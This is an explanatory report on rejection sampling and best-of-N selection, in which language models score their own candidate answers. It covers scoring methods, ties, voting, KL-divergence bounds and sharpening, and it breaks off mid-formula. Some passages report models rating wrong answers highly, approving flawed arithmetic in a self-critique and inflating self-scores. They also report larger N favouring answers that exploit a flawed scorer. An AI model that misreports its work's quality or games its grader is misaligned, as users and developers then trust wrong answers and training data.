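# Rejection sampling with self-graded outputs: how language models select among their own answers, and how the selection fails

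## Sampling many answers and keeping the best-rated

Rejection sampling with self-graded outputs is a method for getting better text from a language model. The model writes many answers to one question and scores each one. A simple rule then keeps the high-scoring answers and discards the rest. Developers use the method to choose the answer a user sees and to choose text for training the model further. Both uses depend on good answers getting high scores, which isn't guaranteed when the model grading the answers also made the errors in them.

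In this report, a *candidate* is one sampled answer together with its *critique* and *self-score*. The critique is a written assessment of the answer, and the self-score is the number a model assigns to its own answer, by whatever method. The *selector* is the rule that uses the scores to choose which candidates to keep.

The method works only because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model therefore maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses, which is how *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, and asking the same question again draws another response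 from that distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt at a programming problem, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and any success counted.

### The statistical method and what language models change

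Statisticians use rejection sampling to draw from a distribution f that they can evaluate but cannot sample from directly. They choose an easier distribution g, and a constant M large enough that M·g(x) is at least f(x) everywhere. They draw a value x from g, accept it with probability f(x) / (M·g(x)), and otherwise discard it and draw again. Each x is drawn at rate g(x) and accepted with that probability, so accepted values occur at rate f(x)/M, which is proportional to f(x). The accepted draws therefore follow f exactly, even if g is a poor match for f. A poor match requires a larger M, which only makes sampling slower, because each acceptance takes M draws on average.

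Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models with human feedback, explains how the statistical term came to apply to language models. The target distribution is high-quality answers to a given prompt, the easy distribution is the current model, and the acceptance test is a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a prompt. Nobody can write down the target density f for good answers, so a fallible score replaces it. The acceptance probability is therefore no longer known, and the accepted answers are not guaranteed to be exact draws from the target distribution.

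The guarantee does hold in one special case. If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, the accepted answers are exact draws from the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. With a fallible grader, the accepted answers are exact draws from the model's distribution reweighted by how readily the grader accepts each answer. If the grader readily accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind becomes more common among the accepted answers than it was among the proposals, even though the procedure runs normally.

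### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and scores each of its answers from 0 to 10. The correct answer is 408. The numbers below are invented, and the question is much easier than those current models get wrong, but its simplicity makes the errors easy to see.

| Candidate | Answer | Self-score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 6 |
| 2 | 408 | 8 |
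| 3 | 398 | 7 |
| 4 | 418 | 9 |
| 5 | 398 | 5 |
| 6 | 408 | 7 |
| 7 | 368 | 2 |
| 8 | 398 | 8 |

*Best-of-N* means drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Here, best-of-8 keeps candidate 4 and returns 418, which is wrong. If sampling had stopped after three draws, the same rule would have kept candidate 2 and returned the correct answer, 408. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a larger N can do harm when the scorer has flaws, because it makes finding an answer that exploits them easier.

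*Threshold acceptance* means keeping every candidate whose score reaches a fixed level. A level of 8 keeps candidates 2, 4 and 8, which give three different answers, while a level of 10 keeps none. Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring candidate, even when all the scores are low, because it compares candidates only with one another.

*Majority voting* ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer. In the example it returns 398, with four votes out of eight. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 sampled solutions per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, without a grader. Voting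 goes wrong when mistaken solutions reach the same answer, as with 398 above. It also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers. Two essays or proofs are almost never identical, so there are no matching answers to count.

Self-grading can find a correct answer that majority voting misses. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 solutions from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Only one solution reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 reached 1, so majority voting returned 1. The researchers then had the same model check each solution many times and averaged its verdicts. The correct solution scored 0.98 and the most common wrong answer 0.36, so keeping the highest-rated solution gave the correct answer. Another wrong answer, shared by eleven solutions, scored 0.76 and would have been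 selected if the correct solution had not been drawn.

Two measurements separate finding a correct answer from choosing it. *Pass@N* is the share of questions for which at least one of N candidates is correct. *Selected accuracy* is the share of questions for which the selector keeps a correct candidate. The multiplication example is a success for pass@8, because candidates 2 and 6 are correct, but a failure for selected accuracy under both best-of-8 and majority voting. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@N equals the accuracy of a selector that always picks a correct candidate when there is one, so no real selector can exceed it on the same candidates.

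If each draw is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct answer in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/4 and N = 8, this is about 90%. The formula holds for a single question, but applying it to an average success rate over many questions can be misleading. If a model succeeds half the time on half of a test's questions and never on the others, its average success rate is also 1/4. Yet its pass@8, the average chance of at least one correct answer in 8 draws, is just under 50%, because more draws don't help with the questions it never gets right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average success rate always gives an upper bound on the true pass@N.

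Chen and colleagues also give the standard way to estimate pass@k from a larger pool. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct answer. For the eight candidates above, two of which are correct, the estimate for k = 4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

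Selected accuracy can be far below pass@N. Chen and colleagues tested the code-writing model Codex-S on 164 programming problems, and it solved 37.7% with one sample. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one with the highest average probability per token under the model, selected accuracy rose to 44.5%, while pass@100 was 77.5%. Selecting by the model's own probabilities thus gained roughly 7 of the 40 percentage points available. Drawing more samples does not close the gap by itself. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of repeated sampling, reports results for a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, pass@N climbed from 82.9% to 98.44%, while selected accuracy, by majority vote or reward model, rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. These models are old and weak by present standards, so their scores are a poor guide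 to those of models in 2026. The arithmetic is the same for any model, however, and in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still state that a larger N helps only if the candidates are varied and the selector is reliable.

### Choosing what to show and choosing what to train on

When the purpose is to answer a user, the selector runs once per question and the model doesn't change. Every query requires N generations plus the scoring. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use similar techniques.

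For training, developers run the procedure over a large set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected answers, adjusting its parameters to make such answers more probable. A wrong answer that is selected then affects more than one user, because the model learns from it. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for this use and "best-of-N" for picking answers to display, but the literature is not consistent. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for a system that only picked answers to display.

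Training also allows selectors that make no sense for a single query. Lambert works through a grid of five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer per prompt yields one training example for every prompt, while taking the five highest scores in the whole grid yields two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best score was 0.6. Threshold acceptance also tends to drop whole questions, typically those where the grader scored the model's answers low. Training also calls for a different measure, the share of kept answers that are correct. In the multiplication example, a threshold of 8 raises that share from one in four to one in three, but two thirds of the training set would still teach wrong arithmetic.

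### From human ratings to self-grading

The first models used to grade answers relied on human judgement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes reward models that predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, and best-of-N selection, which uses them to choose the top-rated of N summaries, with N as high as 2,048. Nakano and colleagues did the same for long answers to questions from the web forum Reddit. People preferred the top-rated of 64 answers from their largest model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time.

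In mathematics, answer keys could replace human raters. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final number matched the key, and trained a second model to predict these labels. For each new problem, this verifier ranked 100 sampled solutions and returned the top one. Accuracy improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to about 400, then began to fall, which the researchers attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the key directly to choose training data. They had a model write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the known answer, and repeated the cycle.

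*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a test of self-grading in which a model is given its own proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%.

Cost was one reason to rely on model judgements anyway. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label costs about $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a human, though the comparison omits several expenses on both sides, such as training the annotators and setting up the model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already shown that developers could train a model to be harmless using harmlessness labels from a model instead of humans, and that crowdworkers judged the results at least as good as those from human feedback.

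Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that human preference data may limit a model to the level of the people who supply it, and that a reward model frozen before training cannot improve along with the model it grades. They therefore removed the separate reward model. Their version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote four candidate answers per prompt and scored each from 0 to 5 three times, with the scores averaged to reduce noise. They then trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate and avoid the lowest-scoring one.

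The other reason is that an answer key can be insufficient or unavailable. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct final number can come from faulty reasoning, that a proof has no final number to compare, and that an open problem has no known solution to check against. Checking answers is usually harder outside mathematics. Bay and Yearick count code with a test suite, proofs in a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step) and numerical answers with a key among the few cases with a dependable check.

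*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a current-scale example of the method, a system that NVIDIA researchers entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgements gave it full marks. If none passed, the models used the critiques to revise the highest-ranked proofs. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of Problems 3 and 6. Both the system's own grading and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest put the total at about 32, with too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the graders probably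 share a blind spot, which more judgements of the same kind would not average out.

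## How a model scores its own answer

Best-of-N and threshold acceptance both need a number for each candidate, and a model can produce that number in several ways. The surrounding procedure hardly changes:

1. Draw N answers to the question, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. For each answer, assemble a grading prompt from the question, the answer and a rubric, which describes what earns each score.
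3. Run the model on this prompt. Either it writes a critique followed by a score, or the software reads a score from the model's token probabilities.
4. Extract the score, and regrade or drop any candidate without a usable one.
5. If the design calls for several grades per answer, repeat steps 3 and 4 and average the results.
6. Keep the highest-scoring candidate, or every candidate that reaches the threshold.
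7. Break any ties, usually at random.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a test that shows why step 4 matters. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini rated its own answers to 50 AIME problems from 0 to 100, ten times each. Only 3 of the 50 cases yielded usable ratings. These ratings hardly varied and averaged 92, although the model solved very few of the problems.

Candidate 4 from the multiplication example might look like this in full:

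| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 17 × 24? |
| Answer | Split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78. 340 + 78 = 418. The answer is 418. |
| Critique | Splitting 24 into 20 and 4 is a valid method, and the final addition is correct. The solution could explain why the split works. |
| Self-score | 9 out of 10 |

The answer gets 17 × 4 wrong; it should be 68. In its critique, the model approves the method and the addition, which are correct, but skips the multiplication. The selector uses only the score of 9. The critique affects the selection only because the model writes it before the score, so it can influence the score.

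The main scoring methods differ in what the grader has to work with, what they cost and how finely they rank:

| Method | Grader's input | Extra cost per candidate | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric grade in the same output | Question, reasoning and answer | Writing the critique and grade | A few whole numbers, with frequent ties |
| Rubric grade from a fresh call | Question and answer | Rereading both, then writing the critique and grade | A few whole numbers, with frequent ties |
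| Probability of a "correct" verdict | Question and answer, plus the reasoning if it is still in the context | One pass over the prompt | Continuous, with few ties |
| Average of several grades | Same as for a single grade | One grading per grade averaged | More levels, but ties remain if the grades repeat |
| Comparison of two candidates | Question and both answers | Grows with the number of pairs | A winner, or occasionally a tie |
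| Token probabilities without a critique | No separate grading input | Almost nothing | Continuous, with few ties |

### Same output or fresh call

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it. If the model writes its grade in the same output as the answer, that text includes the reasoning that led to the answer. In the example, the model predicts the critique and the score from text that contains the line "17 × 4 = 78". Later steps already rely on that line, and the model is probably more likely to continue as if it were correct than to retract it.

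The grade may also depend little on re-examining the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models compute a confidence value while generating the answer, store it in their activations near the answer, and retrieve it when they have to state a number. Earlier conversation can also shift that number. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the changes tracked the number of turns rather than the evidence.

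Asking for a grade in the same prompt as the question can also change the answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, avoided this by letting the model finish its answer first. They then appended a sentence beginning "Now I will rate my confidence in the proposed answer" and had the model continue, so the grade still depended on the reasoning. This adds little computation because the software can reuse the results it stored while the model wrote the answer. Grading takes about 20 extra input tokens and one generated token, whereas an answer typically runs to hundreds.

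In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) used the same arrangement but asked the model, "Would you do better if you started over?" The score is the probability of "No". With 16 samples per problem, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 84% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had first fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 preferences labelled by a separate reward model, so the gain doesn't show what prompting alone would achieve.

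A fresh call starts a new context that contains only the question, the answer and the grading instructions, without any earlier conversation. The developer chooses how much of the original reasoning to keep in the answer. If the grader receives only "418", it has to work out the product itself. Including the full working lets it find the faulty line, but also puts that line back in its input.

A model grades its answer with the same parameters that produced it, so it has the same gaps in knowledge and is prone to the same mistakes. *S²R* (2025) reports that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and check whether the results match. If the model repeats its mistake, the results match and the wrong answer gets a high score.

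Few studies directly compare having a model recheck its answer in the same conversation with having it check the answer in a new one. *ExAnte* (2025) does so on questions that models had to answer as of a past date, without using later knowledge. Later knowledge generally leaked less often after a check in a new conversation, though this measures compliance with the time limit, not correctness.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) gives indirect evidence that models may check their work more when the context is clean. The researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had models complete it with different material in the prompt. When the prompt contained inserted text or earlier conversation turns, the models stopped reasoning sooner and used fewer words associated with self-checking. The evidence is indirect because the models were finishing their own reasoning, not grading a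 completed answer.

### The probability of a verdict

The software can score an answer by reading the probability the model assigns to the word "correct", instead of having the model write a grade. The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues listed the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" after each proposed answer. The score, P(True), was the probability of option (A) as the next token.

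Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks and less on code and worked mathematics. Adding graded examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often the answers are correct. It did less to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which is what best-of-N needs.

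Let p✓ be the probability of the "correct" token and p✗ that of the "incorrect" token. There are two common scores:

odds = p✓ / p✗

normalised probability = p✓ / (p✓ + p✗) = odds / (1 + odds)

If p✓ is 0.72 and p✗ is 0.24, the odds are 3 and the normalised probability is 0.75. The normalised probability always rises with the odds, so best-of-N picks the same candidate with either score. The two scores differ as voting weights. Normalised probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 give two candidates nearly equal weight, while the corresponding odds, 99 and 9, give the first candidate eleven times the weight of the second.

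Both formulas ignore any probability that falls on tokens other than the two verdicts. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, measured the verdict tokens' share for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and found that together they received 96% of the probability on average in the base version and 99.95% in the chat version. The same verdict can also have several spellings, such as "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a score that adds up the probabilities of all such variants before comparing the two verdicts.

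Verdict probabilities rarely tie, since two answers that would both be judged "correct" can still score 0.98 and 0.91. However, this method gives the model no chance to reason between reading the answer and giving its verdict. Cheng and colleagues tried to compensate by inserting filler, such as a countdown from 50 to 1, before the verdict. With 100 candidates per problem, the choice of filler changed how often the top-ranked candidate was correct by about 9 percentage points for the base model and 3 for the chat model. It did not significantly change how well the scores separated correct from incorrect candidates overall.

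The score also depends on how the grading prompt defines a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues instructed the model to reject any solution whose final answer was not in the required box, so a solution with sound mathematics could score low because of its formatting.

### Ties and averages

Written grades tie often because models use few of the numbers available. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded other models' responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. On 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, 67% of pairs tied. At least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time, so the final choice was usually partly random. Selecting by these grades captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

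A wider grading scale does not reliably reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, took the most likely grade for each of two responses and counted how often the two grades tied. When they widened the scale from 9 points to 99, ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Using the probabilities of all the grades helped. The expected grade is Σ k · p(k), where p(k) is the probability of grade k. Suppose two answers each have a 70% probability of getting an 8. If the remaining 30% is on 9 for one answer and on 6 for the other, their expected grades are 8.3 and 7.4, so they no longer tie. On RewardBench, a test made of response pairs in which the better response is known, using the expected grade raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. These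 judges, like Landesberg's, graded text from other sources, so the results show the effect of the scoring format but don't test self-grading directly.

Those figures come from judges that gave a grade immediately. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation of its grade distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The reason is visible in how a grade comes about. If c stands for a critique, q for the question and a for the answer, then

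p(k | q, a) = Σ_c p(c | q, a) · p(k | q, a, c)

Once the model has written a critique, the software can read only that critique's term in the sum. By then most of the uncertainty is gone, because it was about which critique the model would write.

Sampling several critiques and averaging their grades estimates the whole sum. Averaging m independent grades shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√m but takes m times the compute. It also creates intermediate scores. The average of three whole-number grades from 0 to 10 can take 31 values, compared with 11 for a single grade. But averaging cannot remove an error that every critique shares, like the suspected blind spot of the olympiad graders.

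### Comparing candidates directly

A grader that receives two answers at once can look for where they differ. Landesberg tested this with the same GPT-5 judge on 7,000 pairs. Grading the answers separately produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties on 3.9%. With direct comparison, selection captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. When separate grades had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many answers it had scored the same. However, the sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately poor response, and the benefit was not consistent when Landesberg moved from two candidates to four.

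Weaker graders may not benefit from choosing between two responses instead of scoring each separately. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when choosing and 88.0% when scoring separately. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when choosing, reaching 74.2% at best, compared with 79.3% when scoring separately.

Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for 8 candidates and 2,016 for 64. A knockout tournament needs only N − 1. Graders tend to favour an answer because of its position, and the usual correction, running each comparison in both orders, doubles the number of calls.

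Another option is to put all the candidates in one prompt, label them A, B, C and so on, and read the probability of each letter. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes three problems with this method. Position affects the scores, so Ren, Zhao and colleagues averaged over shuffled orders. When several answers are correct, they split the probability, so each looks doubtful. And when every candidate is wrong, one still ranks first, so they added "None of the above" as an option. They also tested a hybrid that uses the letter probabilities to choose an answer, then scores that answer with a separate yes-or-no question. The second score doesn't depend on the competing answers, so it is better suited to a single threshold across many questions.

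### Scores without a critique

The scores that take the least compute come from probabilities the model already computes as it writes. One is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, which was used for the Codex-S result in the previous section. It uses only the probability of the token drawn at each step.

*Self-certainty*, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, uses the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step. For an answer of n tokens y₁ to yₙ and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

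self-certainty = −(1 / (nV)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

Here i runs over positions in the answer, j runs over the vocabulary and x is the prompt. The formula measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution, in which every token has probability 1/V. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform prediction contributes 0, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 contribute about 2.08. Every token has equal weight in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how low the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

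The model does not reread its finished answer for this calculation. If it assigns high probability to the tokens in an incorrect equation such as "17 × 4 = 78", those tokens raise the score. The method also requires the full set of probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Ren and colleagues could not run some of their methods on GPT-3 because its interface returned only the five most likely tokens.

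Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Taking the first usable answer gave an accuracy of 49.1%. Keeping the candidate with the highest self-certainty gave 54.6% with 8 candidates and 56.7% with 64. Majority voting did better, with 58.6% and 63.4%. Weighting the votes by self-certainty rank did slightly better still, with 58.9% and 64.1%. With N candidates, this method gives the one ranked r by self-certainty (N − r + 1)^p votes for its final answer, and the test used p = 1.2. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary majority voting, and a very large p gives best-of-N.

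On LiveBench-Math, a newer mathematics test, self-certainty was the only probability-based score in the comparison whose results kept improving up to 64 candidates. Results for the others levelled off or declined after 16. On MATH, average log-probability tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, such as those that repeated themselves.

Candidates can even be scored before they are complete. In *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the model's internal activations across partial answers and finish only the candidate closest to the rest.

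### Measured differences between methods

Asking the model about its answer has usually worked better than using the probability of the answer's text. Ren and colleagues drew four answers per question from Google's PaLM-2 Large on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Selecting by total log-probability gave 48.2% accuracy, and averaging over length raised this to 52.8%. The lettered choice reached 58.3% and the yes-or-no probability 59.1%. With GPT-3, the lettered choice did better, at 72.2%, while the yes-or-no probability reached 67.8%, barely above log-probability's 67.2%.

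Cheng and colleagues found a similar advantage for verdict-token odds on 500 MATH problems with 100 candidates each. For both versions of Qwen3-1.7B, the odds were better than the likelihood-based scores at ranking correct candidates above incorrect ones. But on the chat version, a score based on the likelihood of the whole answer ranked a correct candidate first almost as often as the odds did, except on hard problems.

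The evidence is less clear for difficult science questions. On 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that correctness for gpt-4.1-mini had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement among samples, 0.21 with the average of ten written ratings and 0.19 with P(True). With so few questions, these differences are within the margin of error.

Taubenfeld and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four reasoning datasets. They measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question, where guessing would give 50%. They also used each score to weight a majority vote over ten answers. An answer with score c received weight proportional to exp(c/T), and they tuned T separately for each model and method.

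| Score | Correct answer ranked higher | Calibration error | Relative accuracy gain over an unweighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.2% |
| Written grade, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.4% |
| Average token probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 1.1% |

The 0-or-1 grade had the lowest calibration error and was the least useful for selection. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain how this can happen with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If the model scored every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but could not help choose between two answers to the same question. Landesberg's data show a milder case, in which GPT-5's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses but at only 0.27 among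 responses to the same prompt.

Even the best score in the table worked only when combined with voting. When Taubenfeld and colleagues instead picked the answer with the highest P(True), accuracy was lower than with an ordinary majority vote, by 1.9% in relative terms with five answers and 4.5% with ten.

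## What keeping the highest self-score optimises

Best-of-N and threshold acceptance select answers by their scores, without checking whether the answers are correct. They improve accuracy only to the extent that, among answers to the same question, the better ones get higher scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues got lower accuracy by keeping the answer with the highest P(True) than by taking a majority vote, even though the selection worked as designed.

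For best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a scorer that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. Grades of 7.1 and 7.2 select the same answer as grades of 1 and 10. In reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs, the spread of the scores also matters. In the paper's experiments, a perfectly accurate scorer with compressed scores improved a model more slowly than less accurate scorers with a wider spread. Threshold acceptance also depends on the level of the scores. Adding two points to every grade leaves the best-of-N winner unchanged but lets more candidates past a fixed threshold.

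In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Those differences can't help to choose among the candidates for one prompt. Selecting by grade found the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

### The distribution of selected answers

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y to a given question, and A(y) the probability that its critique of y ends in a grade at or above the threshold. Threshold acceptance then produces answer y with probability

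P(y | accepted) = π(y) · A(y) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y′) · A(y′)

The accepted answers follow the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Z is the share of candidates that pass, so it takes 1/Z draws on average to get one that passes. An answer the model never writes still has zero probability after selection.

The distribution for best-of-N comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose that each answer has a fixed score and no two answers tie. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, which has probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the cases in which all N score strictly lower leaves the cases in which y wins:

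P(y wins) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Suppose a model writes each of two answers 1% of the time, and one has the highest score of all while the other ranks in the middle. With N = 8, best-of-N returns the top-scoring answer 7.7% of the time and the middle one 0.06%. With N = 100, it returns the top-scoring answer 63% of the time and the middle one practically never. Best-of-N can only return an answer that was drawn, so it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than N. If the model writes the correct answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in ten thousand runs, even with a perfect scorer.

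A standard measure of how far selection moves the model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer that selection returns, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become, then average over the answers returned. The result is zero if selection changes nothing, and it is large if selection often returns answers that the model would rarely have written. Developers usually want a small value because it suggests that the model's existing abilities have survived. For best-of-N,

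KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. To see where the expression comes from, suppose that every individual answer is very improbable, and let u be the share of the model's draws that a given answer outscores. For an ordinary draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence between these two distributions is log N + (N − 1) · E[log u], and the average of log u for the winner is −1/N.

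The bound is 1.20 for N = 8, 3.62 for N = 100 and 8.21 for N = 10,000, so it grows slowly compared with the number of samples. Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had used it as the exact value. It can be far too high when the model has few distinct answers. With two equally probable answers, for example, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to several related measures of divergence.

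Threshold acceptance moves the model slightly further for the same number of draws. If each answer has a fixed score and one draw in N passes, the divergence is exactly log N, which is almost 1 more than the best-of-N bound when N is large. This is because a threshold at the top 1% rejects every answer below it, whereas the best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

None of these quantities depends on how good the scores are. The bound is the same whether the scorer ranks answers by correctness or by length. The selected answer's win rate against ordinary answers doesn't measure the scorer's quality either, if the same score decides which answer wins. For any score without ties, each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the best of N beats one further draw with probability N/(N + 1), which is 89% when N = 8.

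### Sharpening

Selection only reweights answers that the model already writes. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that a model can't create information it lacks by processing its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the gain from selecting with the model's own judgement is instead computational. A model may be able to recognise a good answer that it rarely produces, just as a person can check a completed sudoku faster than they can fill one in. Selection uses this ability to move probability towards the answers the model rates highly, which Huang and colleagues call *sharpening*.

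The proofs cover one self-score, the log-probability of the whole response. With this score, checking is easier than generating. A model can compute the probability of a given response in one pass, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable response.

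The number of draws sharpening needs depends on how often the model already writes its most probable response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a *coverage coefficient*, the average over prompts of 1/π(y\*), where y\* is the most probable response. If y\* has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000, and it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing y\*. They prove that a model fine-tuned on best-of-N winners will concentrate its probability on y\* for most prompts, given enough prompts and a number of draws per prompt that grows in proportion to the coefficient. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows with the coefficient. Under further assumptions about the model, reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can avoid this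 dependence.

These theorems concern reaching the most probable response, not whether it is correct. Huang and colleagues tested its correctness on mathematics, logic and science questions, mostly with small open models. Keeping the most probable of up to 50 responses was more accurate than taking a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task, but not always more accurate than greedy decoding. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws, and in some cases accuracy then fell. One cause was that the model was too weak for its probabilities to indicate correctness. Another was that every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the rule could favour short responses that skipped the reasoning. With 50 draws, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer, so most of the remaining errors came from selecting a wrong one.

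Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact condition for when sharpening improves correctness. Suppose that a procedure multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(t · s(y)), where s(y) is its score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising t shifts probability towards high scores. If q(y) is the true quality of an answer, then

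rate of change of average quality with t = Cov(q, s)

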